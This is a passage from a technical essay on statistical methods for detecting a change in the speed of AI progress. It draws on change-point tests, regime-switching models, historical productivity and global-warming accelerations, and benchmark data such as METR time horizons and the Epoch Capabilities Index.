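A doubling of the rate of progress at first adds 2.5 points per release to the sum, but the additions shrink as the forecasts adapt to the faster gains. If the rate doubles just as monitoring begins, the expected sum reaches the boundary after 37 months. If it doubles four years later, reaching the boundary takes 44 months from the doubling, even though the analyst knows the old rate better by then. The delay is longer because the boundary has moved outward and the sum includes four years of errors that carry no information about the change. Those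 old errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and may well have pushed the sum in the wrong direction.

Much of the delay comes from guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate over an unlimited future. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2008), in *Sequential testing with uniformly distributed size*, found that only about 2 percentage points of the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm are used before the series reaches ten times the length of the initial period. If the initial period is four years, the rest of the allowance covers false alarms that would come only after decades of monitoring, which is too late to matter for a rule about AI progress.

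Later designs move the boundary or discard old errors. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000), in *Monitoring Structural Changes with the Generalized Fluctuation Test*, estimate the parameters from a moving window of recent data, and in their simulations this did better than one of the 1996 rules when the change came late. Aue and Horvath (2004), in *Delay time in sequential detection of change*, analyse weighted sums. A common version of the weighting multiplies a boundary by

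$$\left(\frac{k}{T+k}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $k$ is the number of new observations and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and one half. With 24 old gains, three new ones and $\gamma = 0.45$, the factor is 0.37, so a change right after monitoring starts has a much lower boundary to cross. The factor approaches 1 as monitoring goes on, and the whole boundary has to be scaled up a little to keep the same false-alarm rate. Late changes therefore take longer to detect.

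Otto and Breitung instead sum the forecast errors backward from the newest observation, over every possible length. One of these sums stops close to the break, so it leaves out most of the earlier noise. Page's CUSUM does something similar by resetting to zero, and *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (2013) shows that its detection delay depends less on when the change occurs than an ordinary running sum's does.

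The table gives average delays, in observations, from Otto and Breitung's simulations with a history of 200 observations and a rise of 0.8 standard deviations.

| Time from start of monitoring to break (in history lengths) | Chu and colleagues' boundary | Straight-line boundary | Backward sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 46 | 28 |
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 34 |
| 3 | 112 | 162 | 57 |
| 5 | 137 | 255 | 81 |

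The straight-line boundary detects early breaks faster and late ones much more slowly. Backward sums are fastest in every row. The top two rows matter most for AI, because four years of history followed by 12 or 20 years of monitoring is unrealistic.

Monitoring several measures together might also reveal a change sooner if they break at the same time, as Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009) suggest in *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*. An acceleration in AI should affect both the ECI and time horizons, but the two cover many of the same models, so they provide less independent evidence than two unrelated series would.

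### Hamilton's regime-switching model

In 1989 James Hamilton proposed a model in which growth depends on a hidden state. For GDP, the states are expansion and recession, each with its own average growth rate. After each observation, the analyst updates the probability of being in each state instead of accepting or rejecting a break. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) sets out the calculation, which has the same two steps as Shiryaev's rule but also allows the series to return to an earlier state.

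For AI progress, let the slow state have an average gain of 2.5 points and the fast state 5. Suppose that a slow series has a 2% chance of turning fast before each release, and a fast one has a 5% chance of turning slow again. If $p$ is the probability of the fast state after the last release, the probability before the next one is

$$q = 0.95\,p + 0.02\,(1-p)$$

When the new gain $x$ arrives, the analyst multiplies the odds of the fast state by the likelihood ratio:

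$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times e^{0.6\,(x-3.75)}$$

The number 3.75 is halfway between the two averages, and 0.6 is their difference divided by the variance of a gain.

The example starts with a 2% probability of the fast state and a first gain of 6 points. The odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. The likelihood ratio is $e^{1.35}$, or 3.86, which raises the odds to 0.079 and the probability to 7.3%. Before the second release, the probability becomes $0.95 \times 7.3\% + 0.02 \times 92.7\%$, or 8.8%. The table continues the calculation with invented gains.

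| Release | Gain | Probability before the gain | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the gain | Probability in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2% | 3.9 | 7% | 65% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 9% | 2.1 | 17% | 82% |
| 3 | 7.0 | 18% | 7.0 | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 58% | 1.6 | 68% | 91% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 66% | 5.2 | 91% | 91% |

The probability passes 90% at the fifth release, ten months after the starting point. The five gains average 5.8 points, which is somewhat high for the fast state, since five gains from that state would average that much or more only about one time in five. If every gain were exactly 5 points, the probability would pass 90% at the ninth release, after 18 months.

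### Real-time and smoothed probabilities

The last column of the table shows the *smoothed* probability, which uses later gains to reassess earlier dates, so the analyst can calculate it only once all five gains are known. The *filtered*, or real-time, probability is calculated after each gain and uses only the gains observed by then.

At release 2 the smoothed probability is 82%, so a chart drawn later would make it look as if the model detected the acceleration almost immediately. An analyst at the time would have seen a probability of 17%, and would not have seen one above 80% until release 5, six months later. Smoothed probabilities are better for estimating when a change happened, but using them to measure the detection delay makes it look too short.

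Filtered probabilities still involve hindsight if the analyst estimates the average gains and switching probabilities from the full record, or uses revised data. Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, therefore recommends recalculating each past probability from the data as originally published. For AI, this would mean using METR's time horizons as they stood before METR corrected them.

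Waiting a little partly solves this problem. *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* reports that waiting for one more quarter of GDP data before making a call reduces the risk of misclassification. The next section examines whether such rules have worked quickly enough in practice for recessions and productivity.

### A fast state that has never occurred

Economists can use past recessions and expansions to estimate the average growth rate in each state and the chance of leaving it. Hamilton describes estimates based on 45 recession quarters between 1947 and 2004, in which GDP shrank at an average annual rate of 1.2%, compared with growth of 4.5% in expansions. A recession quarter was followed by another 78% of the time.

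Automated research has not driven any earlier acceleration, so an analyst using a regime-switching model must assume how fast progress is in the fast state. Past AI data can't supply that speed, because the fitted fast state will reflect whichever past gains were largest. If those gains had another cause, such as the arrival of reasoning models, they would show only how fast progress was then.

The assumed speed can determine the result. With the same five gains and the same switching probabilities, the final probability of the fast state is:

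| Assumed speed of the fast state | Probability after five gains |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old rate | 63% |
| 2 times | 91% |
| 3 times | 77% |
| 5 times | 0.2% |

As with CUSUM, assuming too large a change makes a smaller one look like no change. A fivefold speedup would mean gains of 12.5 points, and gains of 5 or 6 are much closer to the old average of 2.5 than to 12.5. Someone who expects automated research to have dramatic effects could therefore miss its early stages, when the rate of progress has only doubled.

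Setting the assumed speed of the fast state too low does less harm than setting it too high. The probability of the fast state rises more slowly, but a very large gain still favours that state. It is therefore sensible to assume the smallest speedup that would matter for decisions. This choice also suits a slope that keeps rising, passing through a doubling on its way to higher speeds, and never settles around a fixed average.

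### Leaving the new speed open

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the number of observations since the last change, called the *run length*, without choosing a single new speed. After each observation, their method updates the probability of every possible run length based on how well the data from that run alone would have predicted the newest value. The update also allows for the chance that a new run has just begun.

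The analyst supplies the *hazard rate*, which is the chance of a change at each step, and a starting probability distribution for the new parameters, which the method updates as data arrive. The model assumes that parameters before and after a change are unrelated, so it needs no earlier examples of fast progress.

A simplified version of the example assumes that the old rate is known, at most one change occurs and the hazard rate is 2%. The prior for the new rate is a normal distribution centred on the old rate of 15 points a year, with a standard deviation of 15. The five gains then give a 78% probability that the rate has changed. That is below the 91% from a regime-switching model that happened to assume the right new rate, but far above the 0.2% from one that assumed a fivefold increase. If every gain were exactly 5, the probability would pass 90% after ten releases, or 20 months.

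The result still depends on the assumed distribution. If its standard deviation were 150 points a year instead of 15, the five gains would give a probability of only 44%. A distribution that wide puts most of its probability on speeds that predict the data badly, which weakens the case for any change. Adams and MacKay tested the method on records such as 4,050 measurements from a drilled well and three years of daily stock returns, where a new run soon contains dozens of observations. With six AI releases a year, the initial distribution would influence the result for much longer. The basic method also treats the average within a run as constant, so it would approximate a steadily rising slope with a series of steps.

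The table below summarises what each method needs before it can signal. The delays are for a doubling of speed in the random-walk example. For the tests and the monitoring rule, which assume four years of earlier data, the delay is the time needed for a roughly even chance of a signal. For the last two methods, it is the time until the probability passes 90% if every gain equals the new average. The methods control false alarms in different ways, so the delays can't be used to rank them.

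| Method | What the analyst must have or assume | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chow test | The date of the change, from outside the data | 6 months |
| Sup-F test | Enough data after the break to get past the trimming | About 15 months |
| Bai and Perron's methods | Enough data between breaks and after the last one | 15 months or more |
| Andrews's end-of-sample test | A fixed number of recent observations and about 20 older runs of the same length | About 6 months |
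| Chu and colleagues' monitoring | An initial period without a break | 37 months, or 44 if the change comes four years into monitoring |
| Regime-switching model | The speed of each state and the chances of switching | 18 months |
| Bayesian online change-point detection | A hazard rate and a distribution of possible new speeds | 20 months |

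## How late accelerations were confirmed in economics and climate science

In three well-documented cases, researchers took four to twelve years to confirm that a trend had changed speed. In the table, the onset is the date researchers now accept for the change, and the confirmation is the date when most experts agreed it had happened or a formal test found it.

| Change | Onset | First suspicion | Confirmation | Delay |
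|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth slows | 1973 | 1974 | 1979 | About 6 years |
| US productivity growth speeds up | 1995–97 | 1997 | 2000–01 | 4 to 5 years |
| Global warming speeds up | 2013–14 | 2022 | 2026, still disputed | About 12 years |

Economists confirm recessions much faster, usually within a year or two.

### The productivity slowdown of the 1970s

*Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) estimates that labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew in the United States by an average of close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.5% from 1973 to 1995 and about 3% over the following decade. The quarterly figures are so erratic that 43% of them since 1947 show an annual rate above 5% or below zero.

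*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the estimates that economists published at the time. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, put trend growth at 2.8% in 1971. It lowered the figure to 2.4% in early 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Academic economists began to agree on the slowdown only in the late 1970s. Because of the delay, policymakers overestimated how fast the economy could grow and set interest rates too low. Kahn and Rich note that many economists blame this mistake for part of the decade's double-digit inflation.

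Some tests don't detect the productivity slowdown after 1973 even with decades of later data. Edge and colleagues tested productivity growth outside farming from 1948 to 2003 for a single break, and the result was not significant at the usual 5% level. One reason may be that growth recovered in the 1990s, so an average over the years after 1973 includes both slow and fast growth.

### The acceleration of the 1990s

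The first productivity acceleration reported in the 1990s was a false alarm. Late in 1995, Filardo's *Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?* reported that standard tests found a break at the end of 1990, with trend growth rising from 1.0% to 1.7%. But productivity usually dips in a recession and then catches up, and a recession had ended in 1991. After Filardo allowed for this cycle, the break was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%, and it depended on the latest three quarters of data. It disappeared when Filardo used a better measure of output, with prices updated every year. The old measure valued computers at their high 1987 prices and so overstated recent growth.

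Filardo concluded that the trend had not steepened. The real acceleration began at about the time the article came out, but the official statistics hid it for several years. Edge and colleagues compared successive editions of the data with the long-run growth estimates published early each year:

| Year of publication | Reported growth in 1996 | Professional forecasters' estimate of the trend | Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the trend |
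|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 1998 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 2001 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

In early 1997, the published figures suggested that productivity growth had recently slowed. Forecasters reading them had no reason to raise their estimates.

Forecasters were also cautious. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule closely reproduced their estimates:

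$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + 0.115 \times (\text{latest growth} - \text{old estimate})$$

Because the multiplier is small, one unusual year doesn't move the estimate much, but the estimate also takes nearly six years to cover half the distance to a new growth rate. The forecasters' estimates jumped in 2000 because a large revision changed many past years at once. Part of that revision, a new way of measuring GDP, added 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for 1987–94 but only 0.2 points for 1995–98. The new method therefore raised estimates of the trend while slightly shrinking the acceleration.

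In 2000, Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, a prominent sceptic, attributed about half of the acceleration to the economic boom and argued that much of the rest was confined to the computer industry. His estimates of the trend still rose, from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003. By then he had accepted that the new data refuted his earlier position, but maintained that it had been defensible when he wrote it.

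The 2001 recession persuaded most economists that the acceleration was real. If the boom had caused the faster growth, the growth should have ended with it, but productivity held up. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, reached the same conclusion with a formal test of productivity in durable-goods manufacturing. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, reports that Hansen found no break in the early 1970s but did find one in the mid-1990s, dated around 1994 in some series and 1997 in others. Hansen had searched for breaks to within 5% of the end of the data, where the standard thresholds are unreliable, so Van Norden checked the result on simulated data. He found that the probability of such strong evidence without a break was about 1%, not the 0.16% Hansen reported. The result still held, but it came four to seven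 years after the estimated break dates.

### A faster model and its later errors

Kahn and Rich showed that a regime-switching model could have detected the acceleration sooner. In the long run, workers' pay and consumer spending should grow at the same rate as productivity, so the model estimates a trend common to all three. It uses hours worked to separate the trend from the business cycle. The trend grows by 2.9% a year in the fast state and 1.3% in the slow state.

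Kahn and Rich ran the model on the data available each August. The probability of fast growth rose noticeably in 1998, and by 1999 it nearly matched the estimate made with hindsight. If the acceleration is dated to 1997, the model would have given a first sign within a year and a conclusive one within two. It needed the extra series to do this. *Tracking the new economy*, a more technical account of the same work, reports that productivity data alone give too little evidence of the changes. But adding stock prices mostly made the estimates more volatile.

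Part of this success comes from hindsight, because Kahn and Rich designed the model after the acceleration was known. Van Norden also objects that the model treats any speedup as a return to the growth of the 1960s, and that its probabilities ignore uncertainty about the growth rates.

The model did less well in the next decade. In mid-2005 it began to signal a return to slow growth, because pay seemed to be rising slowly. Statisticians then revised the pay figures upward, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich called the signal a false alarm. They put the probability of slow growth below 5% and forecast growth of nearly 3% a year for the next decade. By December 2008, according to van Norden, the model's probability that growth had already been slow in early 2006 was well over 95%. Fifteen months later, it was below 60%.

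Economists now generally date the end of the fast period to around 2005, so the "false alarm" may have been correct. Benati's *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity* had already found signs that the acceleration had levelled off. On this dating, the fast period was about half over when economists agreed that growth had sped up. In *Okun's Law and Procyclical Productivity Fluctuations*, Gordon (2016) later suggested that the productivity surge of 2001–04, which had helped change his mind, may have been partly a measurement illusion.

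### Recessions

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when US recessions officially begin and end. Since 1980 it has announced their starts 4 to 12 months late and their ends 8 to 21 months late. Much of this delay is deliberate, because the committee waits until a turning point is beyond doubt.

Statistical models can be faster than the committee. *Identifying Business Cycle Turning Points in Real Time* (Chauvet and Piger) simulated 40 years of use of a regime-switching model and found that it would have identified both the starts and ends of recessions sooner, with few false alarms. *A comparison of the real-time performance of business cycle dating methods* (Chauvet and Piger, 2005) ran a stricter test, using the original, unrevised figures for employment, industrial production, sales and personal income. In that test,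 the model's main advantage was in identifying the ends of recessions.

Recessions are easier to identify than changes in productivity growth because the economy shrinks instead of growing at a different rate. Analysts can also compare several monthly series and use many past recessions to estimate what the next one will look like.

### Global warming

Global surface temperature has risen by about 0.2°C per decade since the 1970s, with large fluctuations from year to year. In the early 2000s, these fluctuations led to claims that warming had paused, but the apparent slowdown was never statistically significant. By 2022, researchers had begun to suspect that warming was accelerating, after comparing the rate of 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2009 with 0.35°C per decade in 2010–2019.

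*A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) tested four temperature records ending in 2023. The researchers fitted connected straight lines to each record and let the method choose the dates of any changes in slope. It found one change around 1970 in each record and none later. In HadCRUT, a widely used record, the most likely date for a later change was 2012, when the warming rate rose by 53%. With only 11 years of data after that date, the rise would have had to exceed 100% to be statistically significant.

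They then calculated the smallest detectable speedup for other dates. If warming sped up in 2010, its rate would have to have risen by at least 84% for a test in 2024 to detect the change, 58% for a test in 2030 and 39% for one in 2040. If it sped up in 2015, the rise would have to be at least 133% to be detectable in 2024. Beaulieu and colleagues therefore did not rule out a real acceleration. They also showed that the method reports extra breaks, including an acceleration in 2012, if an analyst wrongly treats each year's fluctuation as independent of the last.

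*Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) repeated the analysis with 2024 included and still found no significant change. Foster and Rahmstorf then removed the estimated effects of three natural influences: El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific; volcanic eruptions, whose particles block sunlight; and variations in the Sun's output. Scientists measure each influence separately from global temperature.

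To estimate the effects of the three influences, Foster and Rahmstorf drew a smooth curve through the temperatures and measured how far each month departed from it. They related these departures to the influences, allowing each a delay of some months, and subtracted the estimated effects from the temperatures. They then drew a new curve through the adjusted data and repeated the process until the results settled.

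In the adjusted data, the same test found a change in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five records. Warming after the change was between 0.34 and 0.42°C per decade. Without 2023 and 2024, two of the five records still passed the 95% threshold. The adjustment therefore made the change detectable in two records after about nine years, while the unadjusted data were still inconclusive after eleven.

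The method does not find acceleration in every period. As climate scientists noted on their blog RealClimate (2026), Foster and Rahmstorf found none in a similar study published in 2011. In 2022, Mark Richardson found a significant acceleration in most of the adjusted records but argued that the usual error ranges were too narrow. He estimated that reliable detection would be possible only from about 2026, which is around when Foster and Rahmstorf reported an acceleration.

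Some scientists remain unconvinced. Robert Lund, who worked on the 2024 study with Beaulieu, told Live Science in *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* that the evidence for an acceleration was less certain than the evidence for warming itself. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that they may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024. Any remaining warmth would make the latest slope too steep, because that slope depends heavily on the last points in the series.

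Foster and Rahmstorf did not test explanations for the acceleration, but they note that the leading one is a fall in air pollution, which had been reflecting sunlight. Another scientist told Live Science that it was unclear how much of the extra warming came from outside influences and how much from the climate's own variability.

A measurement that fluctuates less can also help confirm an acceleration. When the 2024 study came out, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said satellites and ocean instruments had already detected an increase in the rate at which the Earth gains heat. That rate varies less from year to year than surface temperature.

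### Why removing known noise shortens the delay

The time needed to detect a change depends on its size relative to the noise. If known influences account for half of the variance of the noise, subtracting them halves that variance without changing the size of the change. In the earlier example of AI progress doubling in speed, halving the variance of the measurement error cuts the minimum delay from 5.3 months to 4.2. If the noise is a random walk, halving its variance cuts the minimum delay from 9.5 months to 5.6.

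Removing noise can help more when the noise is persistent. An El Niño can warm the planet for a year or more, and the Sun's activity rises and falls over about 11 years. Such fluctuations are easy to mistake for a change in slope, so removing them also prevents false alarms. Filardo's adjustment for the business cycle similarly weakened a false signal.

But an adjustment can remove part of the acceleration being measured. Gordon attributed half of the productivity acceleration to the boom, yet faster productivity growth can cause a boom. In the model of Edge and colleagues, employment and investment increase for years when people are slow to recognise that productivity growth has risen. An analyst who subtracts the effect of such a boom also subtracts part of the acceleration. This is less of a problem with El Niño, because scientists can track it in the Pacific without knowing whether global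 warming has sped up.

### What carries over to AI

These speedups were similar in relative size to the near-doubling that Anthropic's index shows with one choice of breakpoint. The long delays in confirming them came mainly from noise. Edge and colleagues note that the standard deviation of productivity growth is about as large as the shifts in its trend. For a random walk with that ratio and one false alarm in 20 years, the minimum delay is 3.4 years, not far from the actual delay in the 1990s. The minimum in the AI example is 9.5 months because the shift is three times the yearly standard deviation. But that standard deviation is an assumption, and if AI progress is more irregular, the delay could be much closer to the economic one.

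Larger changes are much easier to detect. Van Norden simulated changes in Canadian productivity growth, which averaged 1.4% a year, using a test that was given the date of the possible break. The test had an even chance of detecting the change after about five years if growth rose by half, six quarters if it doubled and less than a year if it tripled. A dramatic acceleration in AI would become clear sooner than these historical cases suggest, while a modest one could go unconfirmed for years.

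More frequent data help less than one might expect, because neighbouring observations share much of the same noise. This applies to Hansen's roughly 650 monthly observations, to monthly temperature records, and to successive AI scores based on the same benchmarks.

Revisions are likely to matter for AI too. In van Norden's Canadian data, evidence of a break in early 1999 persisted until a GDP revision in May 2002 removed it. Other revisions created evidence of breaks years after the event. Evaluators also revise AI scores, as METR did with its time horizons. A speedup in AI might therefore be missing from the first published scores, as the productivity speedup was from the first figures for 1996. Unlike economists, evaluators can rerun their measurements on old models if those models are still available.

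AI researchers also have far less history to work with. US productivity data go back to 1947, and warming had followed a fairly steady trend for about 40 years before 2013, while AI indices cover only a few years.

Removing noise from known sources may be the most useful method to borrow. AI scores depend partly on test conditions, such as the time limit, the computing power allowed per question and the software tools available. Evaluators can record these conditions and hold them fixed or adjust for them.

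Growth in the computing power used to train models is different, because it causes real progress. Subtracting its effect could help explain why progress had sped up, but would not show whether it had. In doing so, AI researchers would face Gordon's problem. If automated research makes models better, companies may attract more investment and buy more computing power. Subtracting the effect of all that computing power would then hide part of automation's contribution.

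## Public benchmark data: simulated accelerations and the break of 2024

Public data contain one well-documented acceleration in AI progress. Researchers now date it to 2024, but the strongest evidence for it appeared 20 to 24 months later. A simulation by Ho and colleagues suggests that a doubling of speed should be detectable within two to three months. However, the simulation included far more frontier models than real analysts have, and it allowed many false alarms.

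### How the simulation worked

Ho and colleagues simulated a history of AI in which progress sped up at a known date, then checked how soon their method detected the change. Capability rises at roughly the rate they had measured in real data, 0.55 units a year on their scale, until the start of 2027, when the rate doubles. They assigned 600 models random dates over ten years and set each model's capability to the trend's value on that date, plus or minus a random error. They also created 30 benchmarks whose difficulty keeps rising at the old rate.

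Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the method uses only scores between 5% and 95%. It estimates the models' capabilities with the same formula as the ECI, picks out the frontier models and fits a line with one bend, estimating the date of the bend from the data. If the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeds a set threshold, the method flags an acceleration.

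The researchers varied the size of the acceleration, the amount of noise and the share of models that sped up. (The main text gives the smaller share as 25%, the appendix as 10%.) The last column shows the predictions of the cube-root formula for the minimum delay under the same changes.

| Change in the simulation | Effect on the delay | Prediction of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much noise | 4.1 times as long | 4 times as long |
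| All models speed up, not just a quarter | 27% shorter | 37% shorter |
| Speed quadruples instead of doubling | Slightly shorter | 52% shorter |
| Speed rises eightfold instead of doubling | Little change | 73% shorter |

The formula predicts the effect of noise well and the effect of the share of models fairly well. It also comes close to the simulated delay. For the appendix's example, with a random error of 0.05 units, 60 models a year and one false alarm in 20 years, it gives a minimum delay of 2.2 months. The match is partly luck, because the simulated method has to estimate the old trend and raises false alarms much more often.

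Sixty models a year is realistic, but the simulation puts all of them on the frontier trend, apart from noise. Most real models are smaller or cheaper than the best ones. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists only 12 record-setting models from METR's data that were released between March 2023 and November 2025, or about four and a half a year. With six frontier models a year and the same noise, the formula's minimum rises from 2.2 months to 4.1.

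### Why the size of the acceleration hardly mattered

An eightfold acceleration took about as long to find as a doubling, which is odd. The most likely explanation is that the method uses the size of the slope ratio but ignores its uncertainty. Just after a change, the new slope depends on a few models released close together. Suppose two models are released a month apart, each with an error of 0.05 units. At the old rate, the expected gain between them is 0.046 units, but the error in the gain is 0.07. Even if nothing has changed, the measured slope will be more than twice the true one about a quarter of the time.

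The method can therefore detect a doubling early with some luck, so a larger acceleration would not be detected much sooner. The method also needs a few new frontier models before it can fit a new slope, however steep.

Very fast progress also outpaces the benchmarks. In the eightfold case, three months of progress put models almost a full unit ahead of where they would have been, equal to 21 months of progress at the old rate. The benchmarks don't get harder any faster, so more scores may pass 95% and drop out of the data, which could be why the eightfold acceleration was detected no sooner than the fourfold one. The finding that an acceleration's size barely affects detection time is probably a result of this method, and a rule that weighed the strength of the evidence should detect large accelerations sooner.

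### What fewer false alarms would cost

When Ho and colleagues ran the method on histories with no acceleration, it raised false alarms 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose the method never misses a real doubling in the speed of progress, and an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that one has happened. An alarm would raise that probability to only 40% at the average false-alarm rate, compared with 83% if the rate were 5%.

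Raising the threshold is a poor way to achieve this. The researchers' test on real data used a slope ratio of 2 as its threshold. Even with unlimited data, the estimated ratio for an exact doubling would exceed 2 only about half the time, and a threshold of 2.5 would miss most doublings.

A better rule would compare the change in slope with its standard error. In the earlier search over unknown dates, raising the requirement from 1.96 to 2.95 standard errors cut false alarms from 43% to 5%. After the slope changes, the difference measured in standard errors grows as time to the power 1.5, so the stricter standard takes about 1.3 times as long to meet. Having a tenth as many frontier models roughly doubles the delay. Together, the two corrections lengthen the delay from 2–3 months to about 5–8 months.

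### The real acceleration, step by step

The delay in the real case depends on when the acceleration began. Ho and colleagues put the break in April 2024, although their chart's caption gives March. Another possible start is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The table gives the delay from April and from September.

| Published | Evidence | Months since April 2024 | Months since o1-preview |
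|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR notes a possible speedup | 11 | 6 |
| August 2025 | A forum analysis finds progress about 50% faster | 16 | 11 |
| December 2025 | Ho and colleagues find a slope ratio of 1.95 | 20 | 15 |
| Early 2026 | METR's revised time horizons show a faster trend | About 22 | About 17 |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI finds acceleration on three of four measures | 24 | 19 |

These are delays until someone published evidence. None of the analyses combined a fixed rule with a low, stated rate of false alarms, so they aren't detection delays in the strict sense.

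Part of the delay was a one-time wait for suitable measures to be developed. METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, eleven months after the estimated break, and the method behind the ECI is even newer, so an analyst in 2024 would have had to develop a measure before looking for a break in its trend. Evaluating a model adds comparatively little delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks, including repeated runs and checks for cheating.

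### 2025: a hint and a near miss

The March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported a doubling time of seven months since 2019 and raised the possibility that it had fallen to four months in 2024. Only six of the record-setting models on Ge and colleagues' list came out between the start of 2024 and the paper's publication, so the possible drop was little more than a reason to keep watching.

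The next estimate, from August 2025, showed a weaker acceleration. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days so far that year, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. On these figures, progress in 2024 was only slightly faster than in earlier years, and most of the speedup came in 2025. Anyone who had accepted the four-month figure in March would have had to revise the date of the acceleration, its size, or both.

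In December, Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on real data covering 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year at the break, a ratio of 1.95, which is just short of the method's detection threshold of 2. The method detects simulated doublings in two to three months, but this near-doubling still did not meet the threshold after 20 months.

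The near miss means little, because 1.95 and 2 are practically the same given the noise. The size of the two slopes is more informative. Under Ho and colleagues' formula for converting their scale into time horizons, the horizon doubled every 6.4 months before the break and every 3.3 months after it, close to METR's seven and four months. Some of this agreement is expected, because they fitted the formula to METR's data.

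The wait was reasonable. On the ECI's scale, progress sped up from roughly 9 to 18 points a year, an increase of about 9, compared with 15 in the earlier examples. Ho and colleagues' main analysis starts in 2023, which leaves about 15 months of data on the old trend. With a standard error of 2 points, six releases a year and one false alarm allowed every 20 years, the minimum delay is about 15 months if measurement error is the only noise. If progress also wanders by 5 points a year, 15 months is too short a baseline, and a rule that strict about false alarms would never detect the acceleration. Either real progress is steadier than that, or researchers accepted weaker evidence.

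Progress could also appear to accelerate if companies started training their models for popular tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks that leading developers report with their scores on benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The steeper slope had added about 0.45 units by the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so a 0.12-unit effect could explain only about a quarter of that increase.

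### Early 2026: revised time horizons

METR then released a larger set of tasks and recalculated its horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, reports that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 3.6 and 7.6 months, a slope ratio of 2.1. The post attributes the faster pace to greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

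Forecasters had remained unsure until around then. Cotra, who now works at METR, recalls that in January 2026 it was still unclear whether the recent doubling time was really shorter than the long-run one. Her median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier, and she thought her forecast was much too low.

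#### Does the scale have equal steps?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any attempt to measure acceleration in AI. Measuring acceleration requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree is the same change in temperature, and he argues that AI has no such scale. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, and a ranking alone can't show whether progress is speeding up.

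Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, by contrast, describes the index's scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, and changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. But it adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

Lewis is right that no statistical test can establish that "true" capability has accelerated. The narrower claim is that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured in human working time, used to double in about seven months and later doubled in about four. This holds whether or not each doubling is an equal gain in ability. A flaw in the scale would undermine this claim if it happened to fall where models were in 2024.

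One candidate is the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes, and GPT-5 reached over two hours in August 2025. Models therefore crossed the rest of this stretch around the time of the suspected break, which could have exaggerated the speedup. But the effect should have faded beyond 30 minutes, and horizons still doubled another four and a half times, to 12 hours, on a part of the scale where difficulty rises at a nearly constant rate.

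ErnestScribbler notes another possible flaw, that METR may have had stronger programmers attempt the harder tasks. Their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary programmer, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. This is still untested, and testing it would require data that METR has not published.

#### A wave that was about to break

Ge and colleagues saw signs in the same METR data that growth might soon level off. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 record-setting models and found that its inflection point, after which absolute growth slows, had already passed on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

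The comparison favours the sigmoid, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They fitted it by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises errors in the horizon's logarithm. Measured in minutes, a 10% error for GPT-5 is larger than a 100% error for GPT-4, so the latest few models largely determine the fit.

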